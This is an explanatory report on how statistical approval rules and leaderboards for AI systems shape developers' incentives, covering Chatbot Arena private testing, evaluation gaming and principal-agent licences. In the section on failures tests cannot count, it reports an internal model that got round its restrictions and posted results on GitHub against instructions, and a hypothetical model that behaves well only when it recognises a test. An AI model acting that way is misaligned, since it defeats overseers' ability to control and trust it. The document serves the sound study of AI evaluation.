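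A limit on the failure rate alone may not account for how much damage each failure does. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by nearly every measure, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because the model was so capable. If a more capable system does more damage per failure, it needs a lower limit on its failure rate to keep the expected harm the same. The case also shows that a developer has options between full release and no release, such as restricting who can use the system and for what.

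### A lenient limit in an alignment study

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), of Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, used a limit to protect models' general ability while AI agents tried to maximise their safety scores. The agents proposed training methods to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy. The tests of general ability used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following prompts. The evaluator rejected a method only if the trained model's 95 per cent interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

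This rule fails a method only if there is proof of damage. Chen and colleagues calculate that a method could lower a score by roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass, so the rule can detect a large loss of ability, but passing it does not show that ability is unchanged. Scores on the instruction-following test fell under all ten methods they reported, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points under five of them.

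Part of the leniency comes from comparing two separate intervals. If both scores have a standard error of s, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 3.92s. An ordinary test of the difference, treating the scores as independent, requires a gap of only 2.77s. Using that test would reduce the largest permitted drop to about 8 or 9 points, and the five methods with the largest drops would probably have failed.

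Proving that a model had kept its ability would have required a larger test. With 200 prompts and pass rates near 60 per cent, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4.9 points. A model would have to score about 3 points higher than the original before a developer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it had lost less than 5 points. The lenient rule required little enough testing to apply to every submission, and a developer could follow it with a stricter test of the few methods it might use.

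### Requiring evidence before each stage

In 2026 OpenAI began to require more evidence before going ahead, including during training. In August it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It then had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published in September, that the model did reach the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

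OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

Showing that a system meets a safety limit requires more evidence than a failure count. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI says it is working towards safety cases, and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

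### Failures that the tests cannot count

A bound on the failure rate covers only failures that the tests could trigger and the graders would recognise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that staff had told to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted the results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited use.

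Any such bound is weaker for a system that behaves differently when tested, because its failure rate in tests no longer indicates its failure rate in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1 per cent of the time, 1,000 clean tests reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it can recognise tests and behave well only during them, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests, the same tests leave the odds even.

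For some of the most serious risks, developers do not yet agree on what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or disprove. Developers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before auditors try to certify safety claims. With enough tests, a developer can show that a system rarely deletes customers' files, but it has no similar count to compare with a limit on the risk of losing control.

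## What does each rule reward developers for doing?

The example has so far treated the candidates and their scores as fixed. Suppose instead that a different team built each candidate, and that every team knows the rule in advance and wants its own candidate released. A team can then improve its chances by testing more, submitting more variants, taking bigger design risks or withholding results. Companies competing for places on a public leaderboard face the same choices.

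### Testing more

If B's score of 85 had come from 1,275 items instead of 80 items, its standard error would be 1 point instead of 4. Its lower bound would rise from 77 to 83, above A's 80, so B would win under LCB. Its upper bound would fall from 93 to 87, so B would be further behind D's 97 under UCB.

B's team cannot count on another 85, however. If the team shares the example's prior, it expects a true value of 81.8 and a score of about 82 on all 1,275 items. The table shows B's chance of being released if the other three scores stay the same. The last column is for a team that knows, perhaps from private tests, that B's true value is 85.

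| Rule | Now, with 80 items | With 1,275 items, sharing the prior | With 1,275 items, knowing that B is worth 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 100% | 21% | 85% |
| Highest posterior mean | 0% | 40% | 99% |
| LCB, c = 2 | 0% | 50% | over 99% |
| UCB, c = 2 | 0% | about 0% | about 0% |

Under the plug-in rule, B is already winning with a lucky score that more testing would probably lower, so its team should stop testing. Under the posterior-mean rule, more testing would on average leave B's posterior mean at 81.8, because a correct posterior mean already accounts for what the team expects to find. B's team still gains from testing because B is in second place, where a good enough result would put it ahead of C and a bad one would leave it second. C's team would prefer that nobody test further, because new results could only take away C's lead.

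A team that privately knows B is good expects testing to raise B's posterior mean to about 84.5, while a team that knows B is poor expects testing to lower it. So if testing is cheap, a team's refusal to test its candidate is evidence against that candidate, and managers could lower its prior mean.

LCB rewards testing most directly, because more testing shrinks the penalty whatever the result. Going from 80 to 320 items cuts B's penalty by 4 points, and going from 320 to 1,280 cuts it by another 2. UCB rewards developers for providing less evidence. If B's team reported only about 35 of its 80 results, with the same pass rate, B's upper bound would be just over 97 and B would be released instead of D.

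Adding items to the same test does little to help a candidate that is losing because of suspected systematic error. In the earlier maxmin example, C lost to A because the probability that the test overstated C's performance could be as high as 30 per cent. C's team could win by producing evidence that this probability was below 19 per cent, for instance by showing that C's practice tasks did not resemble the test. Rules based on the worst case reward this kind of evidence, but they also reward teams for thinking of scenarios that hurt their rivals.

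### Long records and small changes

A's lower bound is high mainly because A has attempted 1,476 items. Under LCB, a new system with a true value of 84, 2 points above A's score, would need about 340 items for an even chance of beating A. One with a true value of 82.5 would need about 920. Established systems tend to have long records, so LCB favors them, especially over new systems that are only slightly better.

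LCB also favours small changes to the current system when the developer measures gains over it. In the earlier 400-item comparison, it selected a candidate with a 4-point gain instead of a bolder one with a 7-point gain. With the same rates of change, the bolder candidate would win once the test had more than about 440 items. With 100 items, its lower bound would be more than 3 points below the other candidate's. A team that expects a short test therefore has a reason to submit a minor revision.

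These effects follow from the formula. The claim that they make real developers more conservative is a conjecture, since a company may also care about sales, reputation or being first with something new.

### Submitting more variants

The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants scores, on average, about two standard errors above its true value. LCB with c = 2 subtracts two standard errors, so the selected variant's lower bound is on average about equal to its true value, which leaves no safety margin.

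Suppose a fifth team enters with variants that all have a true value of 80, lower than the expected value of any existing candidate. It tests each one on a separate set of 80 items, with a standard error of 4 points, and submits the one with the highest score. The table shows how often that variant would beat A, B, C and D.

| Rule | With one variant | With 27 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 11% | 95% |
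| Highest posterior mean | 5% | 75% |
| LCB, c = 2 | 2.3% | 46% |
| UCB, c = 2 | 1.2% | 28% |

The team uses 2,160 items to test 27 variants. If it used all 2,160 on one variant, its chance of winning under LCB would remain at 2.3 per cent. UCB has the lowest figures only because D's upper bound is so high. Under UCB, a team that tested each variant on 24 items, as D's did, would win 45 per cent of the time with one variant and 83 per cent with three.

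The posterior-mean rule fails here because its prior is wrong. The calculation treats each variant as a separate draw from the prior, when they are all the same system. Managers who knew this would pool the 2,160 results and get an estimate close to 80. If the variants differed as the prior assumes, submitting more of them would help everyone by making a good one more likely.

Under LCB, the managers can raise the penalty as the number of variants grows. With 27 variants, a c of about 3.1 brings the fifth team's chance back to 2.3 per cent. The required c grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of variants, but the managers have to know how many variants there are. Giving every variant the same items also helps, because identical variants would then get nearly identical scores.

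UCB's weakness is greater when choices repeat. In *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) study a platform that uses UCB1 to choose among options registered by several suppliers. Each supplier earns more when the platform chooses its options. UCB1 tries every registered option separately, so a supplier can get extra trials by registering copies. They prove that every supplier gains by adding copies, whatever the others do and however good its options are. With enough copies of poor options, the platform may never finish exploring, and its regret then grows in proportion to time.

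Their remedy applies UCB twice. The platform first chooses a supplier, based on the average result and total number of trials across all of that supplier's options, and then chooses one of those options. Copying an option no longer brings a supplier more trials, and it makes the supplier's best option harder for the platform to find. Shin and colleagues prove that no supplier can then gain from copying. Since copying might still be free, they suggest a small registration fee to discourage it.

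### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this strategy concerns the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors enter a request, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes, or "battles", into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each AI model has a fixed strength and that the difference in strength between two models determines how often one beats the other.

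Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants on the site under false names and published only the score of the one they chose. They counted 10 such variants from Google between January and March 2025 and 27 from Meta, or 43 from Meta if the site's separate image leaderboard is included. Meta tested its variants just before releasing its Llama 4 models. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

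Singh and colleagues also tried private testing. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena correctly replied that the difference between 1052 and 1069 is within the expected noise because their intervals overlap, but a company can exploit that noise when it can choose which score to publish. If the published ranges are 95 per cent intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and publishing the better of two identical copies' scores gains about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it probably reflects a real difference in quality.

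The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes gains from quality with gains from luck. Arena argues that if variants differ in quality, testing helps a company find its best one, which is part of a benchmark's job, so only the gain from luck is a distortion. Arena simulated that gain and estimated it at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

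A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. A model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 14 points, and the best of 27 about 13. Such a gain can still matter at the top of the table. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the top-ranked model beat the 20th-ranked one in 58 per cent of their battles. That is a difference of about 56 points, or 3 points per place on average, so 13 points would move a model up about four places.

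Arena also said that the bias quickly disappears as new visitors vote. The speed depends on how much weight the site gives the old votes. If a model with 3,000 votes from before its release receives 2,000 more, 60 per cent of the original bias remains when the site counts all votes equally, and none remains when it counts only the new ones.

Extra variants may also bring a company useful data. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9 per cent of visitors' requests when they ran one variant and 19.4 per cent when they ran three. In a separate experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed items and is judged by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

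The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew of the option. Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has room for. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The paper acknowledges that most of Singh's co-authors at the lead institution work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

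Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena instead began labeling scores, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. A company can still keep its other variants' results private.

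### Submitting copies openly

Hays and colleagues show that a company can gain from submitting extra copies of a model even if every submission is public. They assume that a company cares about having the top model in some category, such as models with published weights or models below a certain price. Each copy receives its own votes, so it has its own chance of a lucky score. A copy also changes the competition for every other model, but they prove that this effect is small when there are many votes. Copying helps the company if the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first.

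The proof assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the case most favourable to the site. In simulations based on Arena data, some models gained several places from one or a few copies. The proof and simulations show that the incentive exists, but not how many companies have acted on it.

Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models when submitting them. If the votes produce a different order, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company submits two identical copies and must say which is better before seeing any votes. If the copy it ranked first scores 1069 and the other 1052, both keep their scores. If the scores are reversed, both receive 1052. Either way, the company's best score is that of the copy it ranked first, just as if it had submitted only that copy.

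### Turning intervals into ranks

How a leaderboard ranks models also affects how much testing a company wants. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, defines a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. A model's rank therefore depends on its own upper bound, as in UCB.

With intervals of two standard errors, this method puts all four candidates in joint first place, including D, which was tested on 24 items. More testing can remove a weak candidate from that group. If B's interval is 83 to 87, a candidate that scores 80 on 400 items ties with B because its interval is 76 to 84. With the same score on 1,600 items, its interval narrows to 78 to 82 and it falls behind.

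In July 2025, Arena introduced a weighting method that widened its intervals, and it told readers to expect more ties, especially for models with few votes. Hays and colleagues report that by March 2026 the site did not allow ties. Ranking by score alone removes the advantage of a wide interval, but it gives a company the full benefit of a small lucky lead, which makes extra variants more valuable.

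Companies may not have been able to exploit the wide intervals much, because Arena decides how often each model appears. They could keep each model's vote count low by replacing models frequently, but there is no direct evidence that any company did this to improve its rank.

### Taking riskier designs

Before development starts, a team can also change how uncertain its candidate's true value is by choosing between a routine design and an experimental one. Suppose both designs have an expected true value of 81, but the standard deviation is 1 point for the routine design and 5 for the experimental one. The team will test the finished candidate with a standard error of 1 point.

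Under the plug-in rule, the routine design has a 0.2 per cent chance of beating B's score of 85, and the experimental one has a 22 per cent chance. If the managers instead approved every candidate that scored above 78, the routine design would pass 98 per cent of the time and the experimental one 72 per cent.

*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* proves a general version of this result for contests with normally distributed performance. If fewer than half of the contestants win, each does best to make its performance more variable and less correlated with its rivals', whatever those rivals do. If more than half win, each should do the opposite. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) finds that contestants should maximise variability when in a weak position and minimise it when in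 a strong one.

Only one of the four candidates is released, so every rule rewards developers for taking risks. This includes LCB, which penalises uncertainty about the score but not risk in the design. Once the team has tested the experimental candidate on enough items, its standard error is the same as the routine one's. The experimental candidate then has a 42 per cent chance of beating A's lower bound of 80, compared with 24 per cent for the routine one.

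The managers may welcome more variation in the candidates' true values, because it makes the best candidate better. They can release the experimental designs that turn out well and reject those that turn out badly. This benefit disappears if the test cannot detect the risk, such as a rare but serious failure.

Theorists disagree about how competition for a single prize affects effort. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) cites a 2002 model by Hvide in which contestants take as much risk as possible and make no effort, because luck decides the outcome. But *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) finds that when contestants choose both effort and risk, giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most expected effort for a wide variety of cost functions. Neither result was derived for AI developers, and predicting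 their effort would depend on which model fits them better.

Brookins and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment on the closely related choice of how much evidence to gather before acting. Participants saw 15 face-down cards, each equally likely to be red or green, and predicted which colour was in the majority. Turning over cards made a prediction more accurate but left fewer resources for later predictions. When participants knew nothing about their peers, those competing for rewards gathered more evidence than those paid for their own results. When participants learned both their peers' scores and how much evidence those peers had gathered, the competitors gathered less.

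A leaderboard that shows rivals' scores and how much testing they did resembles the second condition, which suggests that publishing both could discourage careful testing. But the participants were predicting card colours for small payments, so this is only a hypothesis about AI companies.

### Building for the test

All these rules use the score, so they all reward a team for raising it in ways that do not help users. If a team adds 5 points of systematic error to its candidate's score, the candidate gains 5 points under the plug-in, UCB and LCB rules. Under the posterior-mean rule, shrinkage reduces the gain to 4.5 points for A, 1.8 for B and 0.6 for D. More testing reduces shrinkage, so a team gains more from this kind of gaming under the posterior-mean rule when its candidate has been tested more.

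A common defence is to keep the test items secret. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI companies that divide their budgets among abilities while learning which ones each benchmark rewards. Making the benchmarks private reduced the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most of them but increased it on a few. The private versions also weighted the abilities differently, and on some benchmarks this moved the score further from what users needed. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses because they chose many of its settings themselves.

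Competition may also affect how different the candidates are. *Modifying Variability and Correlations* predicts that contestants will try to differ from one another when there are few winners. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites a result by Donahue and Raghavan that ranking models by ordinary win rate can encourage companies to make similar models, while some weighted win rates encourage specialisation. Both results could be true of the same leaderboard, because the first concerns luck and the second concerns which users a model is built to please.

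### Withholding results

A team that cannot submit several variants can test one variant several times and report the best result. If the variant's true value is 80, running five separate tests of 80 items gives the team an 11 per cent chance that at least one lower bound will be higher than A's, compared with 2.3 per cent if it reports all 400 items together.

The rules differ in how they treat a team that reports no test results. LCB never picks an untested candidate, because it has no useful lower bound, while UCB picks it automatically because its upper bound is unlimited. The posterior-mean rule leaves it at the prior mean of 80, so a team whose candidate scored 76 on a large test would do better to hide the result, unless the managers treated a missing result as bad news.

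Some selective reporting is not meant to deceive. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, companies publish a new score only when it is higher than their previous best. If a system never changed and the company tested it independently in each of the 40 rounds, its published score would end about 2.2 standard errors too high.

Under minimax regret, a team can also gain from a rival's presence. In the earlier interval example, the rule released A when D was available and B when D was not. A's team would therefore want D to stay in the comparison, and could even submit a barely tested candidate of its own, with no chance of being released, to get the same effect.

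### Waiting before a model can be used

Rules about timing can change what developers submit for testing. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version.

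annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a more specific rule. A developer would send an auditor a short fingerprint of each checkpoint's exact weights, and could not use that checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days later. The wait would start at 10 days and might increase to 90. The developer could keep training in the meantime.

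A stricter version would also stop the developer from training the next checkpoint during the wait. annawang rejects it partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Safety testers would see the model less often and might discover a problem later. With a 30-day wait, submitting ten checkpoints instead of two would add 240 days to a training run. If the wait blocks only internal use, extra checkpoints do not delay training.

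No data yet support this argument about incentives. The size of the incentive also depends on how much a wait slows AI development. Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

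## Can an approval rule keep weak candidates from being submitted?

An approval test affects which systems developers submit, though approvers usually judge it by how often it is wrong about the systems they receive. If approval is valuable enough, a developer may submit a system it knows is poor in the hope that it passes, and an approver who receives many such systems will approve some by chance.

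Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal, such as a regulator or a large customer, decides whether to approve a system. The agent is the developer, who knows more about the system, pays for the test and profits from approval. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) credits Aleksey Tetenov with introducing this version of statistical testing in 2016.

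### When a failing system is worth submitting

Let C be the cost of being tested, R the value of approval, and α the false-approval rate, which is the chance that a system below the standard passes anyway. A developer who knows that its system is below the standard expects to make αR − C by submitting it. Submitting therefore pays if

α > C/R.

With a cost of $10 million and a market worth $200 million, the break-even approval rate is the cost divided by the market value (C/R), or 5 per cent. The developer of a bad system expects to lose $2 million if the false-approval rate is 4 per cent and to gain $10 million if it is 10 per cent. The rule makes submission worthwhile for good systems but not for bad ones when good systems pass more often than C/R and bad ones pass less often.

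*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a drug company pays $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 5 per cent of ineffective drugs and 80 per cent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million, so it has no reason to run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If companies then ran trials on 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

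The burden of proof changes how large a market must be to make submission profitable. In the earlier example with 1,000 safety tests and a limit of 0.5 per cent, a system exactly at the limit passes 4 per cent of the time if approval requires proof of safety, and 97 per cent of the time if rejection requires proof of danger. If the full set of tests costs $10 million, submitting the system is profitable when the market is worth more than about $250 million under the first rule, or about $10 million under the second.

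The condition also deters developers from submitting many failing variants, provided that they pay for each test. Submitting N failing variants costs NC and has at most an Nα chance of producing an approval, so if submitting one loses money on average, submitting N does too. If a single fee covers every variant, this protection disappears. With a false-approval rate of 4 per cent, 27 independent failing variants have a 67 per cent chance of at least one approval.

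Bates and colleagues applied the condition to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million. The last column follows from their figures.

| Evidence required | Chance of approving a placebo | Market value at which a placebo breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Two significant trials | 0.06% | $80 billion |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | $10 billion |
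| At least one significant trial out of two | 4.9% | $1 billion |

The agency uses more judgement than these rules allow, and the last rule is looser than the agency's normal practice. However, the agency did approve the drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without.

### Choosing the threshold

Bates and colleagues prove that a rule gives the approver the best possible worst-case outcome exactly when applicants with failing systems cannot expect a profit. In the worst case, almost every potential applicant has a failing system, so a rule does harm unless it deters those applicants. But an approver who knew that most applicants had good systems might tolerate some failing submissions to approve more good systems.

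*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) considers an approver who weighs false approvals against missed effective products, and a developer who chooses the size of its trial. A lower threshold makes the test stricter, and below a critical threshold no developer with an ineffective product enters. Lowering the threshold further cannot reduce false approvals, which are already zero, but it drives away or rejects more effective products. The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one, though it may be above it if the approver cares enough about missing effective products.

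The critical threshold is again C/R, where C is the cost of the smallest permitted trial. If a product is only as good as existing ones, its probability of passing equals the threshold regardless of the trial's size, so its developer has no reason to pay for a larger trial.

Hossain and colleagues collected rough public figures for three kinds of drug, with median fixed costs of about $650 million for cancer drugs, $140 million for heart drugs and $890 million for vaccines. They conclude that the usual 5 per cent threshold suits drugs with roughly median revenue. For a cancer drug expected to earn $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10 and 20 per cent, so a 5 per cent threshold may deter submissions of effective drugs without keeping out any more ineffective ones.

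This seems more favourable to loose thresholds than the analysis by Bates and colleagues, mainly because the two count different costs. For a drug worth $10 billion, a cost of $650 million gives a break-even rate of 6.5 per cent, while a cost of $50 million gives 0.5 per cent. The larger figure includes research and development, and is the right one if the company knows from the start that the drug will not work. If the company finds out just before the final trials, it has already spent most of that money, and only the $50 million cost of the trials can deter it.

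An AI developer with a finished model is in the second position. If testing costs $100,000 and approval is worth $200 million, the developer breaks even with a 0.05 per cent chance of approval, or 1 in 2,000. To deter weak candidates, the approver would need a very strict test or a large entry fee. Both drug studies compare published costs and revenues with a model, so neither shows that companies submitted fewer weak drugs when a threshold became stricter.

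### Rewards that grow with the evidence

A pass mark gives the same reward for a narrow pass as for an excellent result. Bates and colleagues propose a statistical contract instead:

1. The approver publishes a menu of licences. Each licence states the most profit that the developer may make after each possible test result.
2. The developer chooses a licence and pays C for the test.
3. The test result determines how much profit the licence allows.

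To deter submissions of systems that fail the standard, the approver offers only licences whose expected value for any such system is at most C. Dividing the licence's value by C then gives an e-value for the null hypothesis that the system fails the standard. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis.

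An e-value can be read as the winnings from a $1 bet that the system is good, at odds that are fair or worse if it is not. Suppose an acceptable system must pass more than 80 per cent of tasks. Each pass multiplies the bet by 1.125, and each failure halves it. For a system with a true pass rate of 80 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. The bet loses money on average for a worse system, and grows by an average of 6.25 per cent per task for a system with a 90 per cent pass rate. The table shows the licence after 100 tasks if the developer paid $10 million.

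| Tasks passed | Value of the $1 bet | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $0.01 | $0.1 million |
| 85 | $0.68 | $6.8 million |
| 90 | $39 | $392 million |

The approver has to know the value of the market to set a pass mark that deters failing systems. With these licences it needs to know only C, because they limit the developer's profit. But it must be able to enforce that limit, and the Food and Drug Administration does not cap drug companies' profits.

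The approver can offer every licence that meets the condition and let the developer propose one. If the market is worth at most R and the standard has a single borderline case, a developer who cares only about expected profit will choose a licence that pays R if the evidence is strong enough and nothing otherwise. Its false-approval rate is exactly C/R. This is an ordinary pass mark set at the break-even rate, which is 20 per cent when the market is worth five times the cost C and 2 per cent when it is worth fifty times.

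### Stopping while ahead

A developer who sees results as they arrive could stop the test during a lucky run. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) works out which contracts remain safe even then. If the approver pays only at the end, the reward divided by C must be an e-process, a running total that is an e-value whatever stopping rule the developer uses. The bet above qualifies because no rule for when to quit a fair game makes it profitable on average.

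An approver may instead want to reward a system's progress during the test, such as by letting it serve more users as evidence builds up. The approver cannot take back those rewards if later results are worse. Chugg and colleagues handle this by tying each reward to a milestone, reached when the system's $1 bet grows to $a. A failing system has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching that milestone, so a payment of r there averages at most r/a. The contract is safe if these average payments add up to no more than C across all milestones.

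With a fee of $10 million, the approver could pay $20 million when the bet reaches $5, $60 million at $20 and $300 million at $100. The expected costs of these payments are at most $4 million, $3 million and $3 million, respectively. For a system with a true pass rate of 90 per cent, the bet would reach the three values after roughly 45, 80 and 125 tasks.

In this model, the developer pays only at the start. If each extra task also costs money, submitting a failing system remains unprofitable, but some developers with good systems may stop early or not submit at all.

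### Getting developers to make honest claims

The approver may also want to know how good the developer believes its system is. Suppose the developer sets the odds of its bet by claiming a pass rate q, so that a pass multiplies the bet by q/0.8 and a failure by (1 − q)/0.2. If it believes the pass rate is 90 per cent and claims so honestly, it expects the bet to grow by an average of 6.25 per cent per task. Claiming 100 per cent raises that average to 12.5 per cent, but the developer then loses everything at the first failure. It would have money left after 100 tasks only about once in 38,000 tries, but its expected profit would still be higher because the payout would be so large.

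Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, shows that the same problem affects claims about an average gain, and designs contracts that avoid it. One of them pays

C·(1 + η·[K(x − m) − K(x)]),

where m is the claimed gain, x is the measured gain, η is a number between 0 and 1, and K is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at zero. The developer earns more when the result is close to its claim and less when the result is close to zero. For normally distributed errors, the true gain is the most profitable claim, even if the developer does not know how noisy the test is. A system with no true gain loses money on average under every claim.

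Suppose the true gain and the standard error are both 2 points, K has a standard deviation of 2, η is 0.9 and the fee is $10 million. An honest developer expects to receive $11.4 million, while one that claims a gain of 4 points expects only its $10 million fee back. The reward for honesty is small in this example, but Ramdas shows how to add a payment that grows with the evidence without changing which claim is best for the developer. The method assumes that the developer maximises expected profit, makes its claim before the test and cannot falsify the data.

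### Why some standards cannot be enforced perfectly

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which standards could produce a perfect market, where every developer with a compliant system enters and every other developer stays out. In their model, the regulator sees only a system's outputs, charges an entry fee and issues licences like those described above. Each system has an evidence distribution, which gives the probability of every possible test result.

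They prove that such licences exist if and only if the evidence distributions that fail the standard form a credal set, meaning one that is closed and convex. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so a system exactly on the limit fails. "Convex" means any blend of failing systems also fails.

Many reasonable standards violate the second condition. Suppose a system's error rate must be below 10 per cent for each of two groups of users. One model has error rates of 4 and 14 per cent, and another has 14 and 4 per cent, so both fail. If a developer sends each request to one of the two models at random, with equal probability, the combined system has an error rate of 9 per cent for each group and passes.

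The proof uses the fact that a licence's expected value for a blend is the average of its expected values for the two models in the blend. If neither model's expected value exceeds the entry fee, the blend's cannot either. The regulator must therefore admit at least one failing model or exclude the blend, along with any single model that has errors of 9 per cent for both groups and produces the same evidence. Conversely, if the failing distributions form a credal set, a flat boundary separates them from any compliant distribution, and the regulator can turn that boundary into a licence.

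Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem, and both have drawbacks here. The regulator can ban every blend of failing systems, but then a system's two error rates must add up to less than 10 per cent, which excludes a system with errors of 6 per cent for both groups. It can instead limit the average error, but the two models and their blend all average 9 per cent, so they would all pass or all fail. The problem is common because a regulator that sets several requirements usually fails a system for missing any one of them.

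Singh and colleagues describe blending as a way to evade regulation without improving the models. Whether it is evasion depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to keep each user's risk of an error below 10 per cent, the blend achieves that.

### How much data the theorem allows for

The averaging argument holds when the licence depends on one draw from the evidence distribution. It fails when the regulator sees many independent items, because the blend can then produce records with low error rates for both groups, which neither model is likely to produce alone.

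Suppose the regulator tests 2,000 items for each group and approves a system only if both error rates are significantly below 10 per cent at the 5 per cent level. With a $10 million fee and a $200 million market, no developer of a failing system can expect a profit. The 4-and-14 model almost never passes. A system with errors of 9 per cent for both groups passes about 19 per cent of the time, so its developer expects to make $28 million. The market is still not perfect, because a system with errors of 9.9 per cent would pass less than 1 per cent of the time and its developer would stay out. Testing more items would narrow the range of good systems whose developers stay out.

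The paper's experiments simulate the licences and involve no real developers deciding whether to enter. In the first experiment, the regulator prohibited three distributions over three outcomes, each with probabilities of 35, 35 and 30 per cent in a different order. An even blend of the three gives each outcome a probability of one third. A regulator that compared the results with each prohibited distribution separately granted the blend a licence, while one that tested the results against all blends of those distributions did not.

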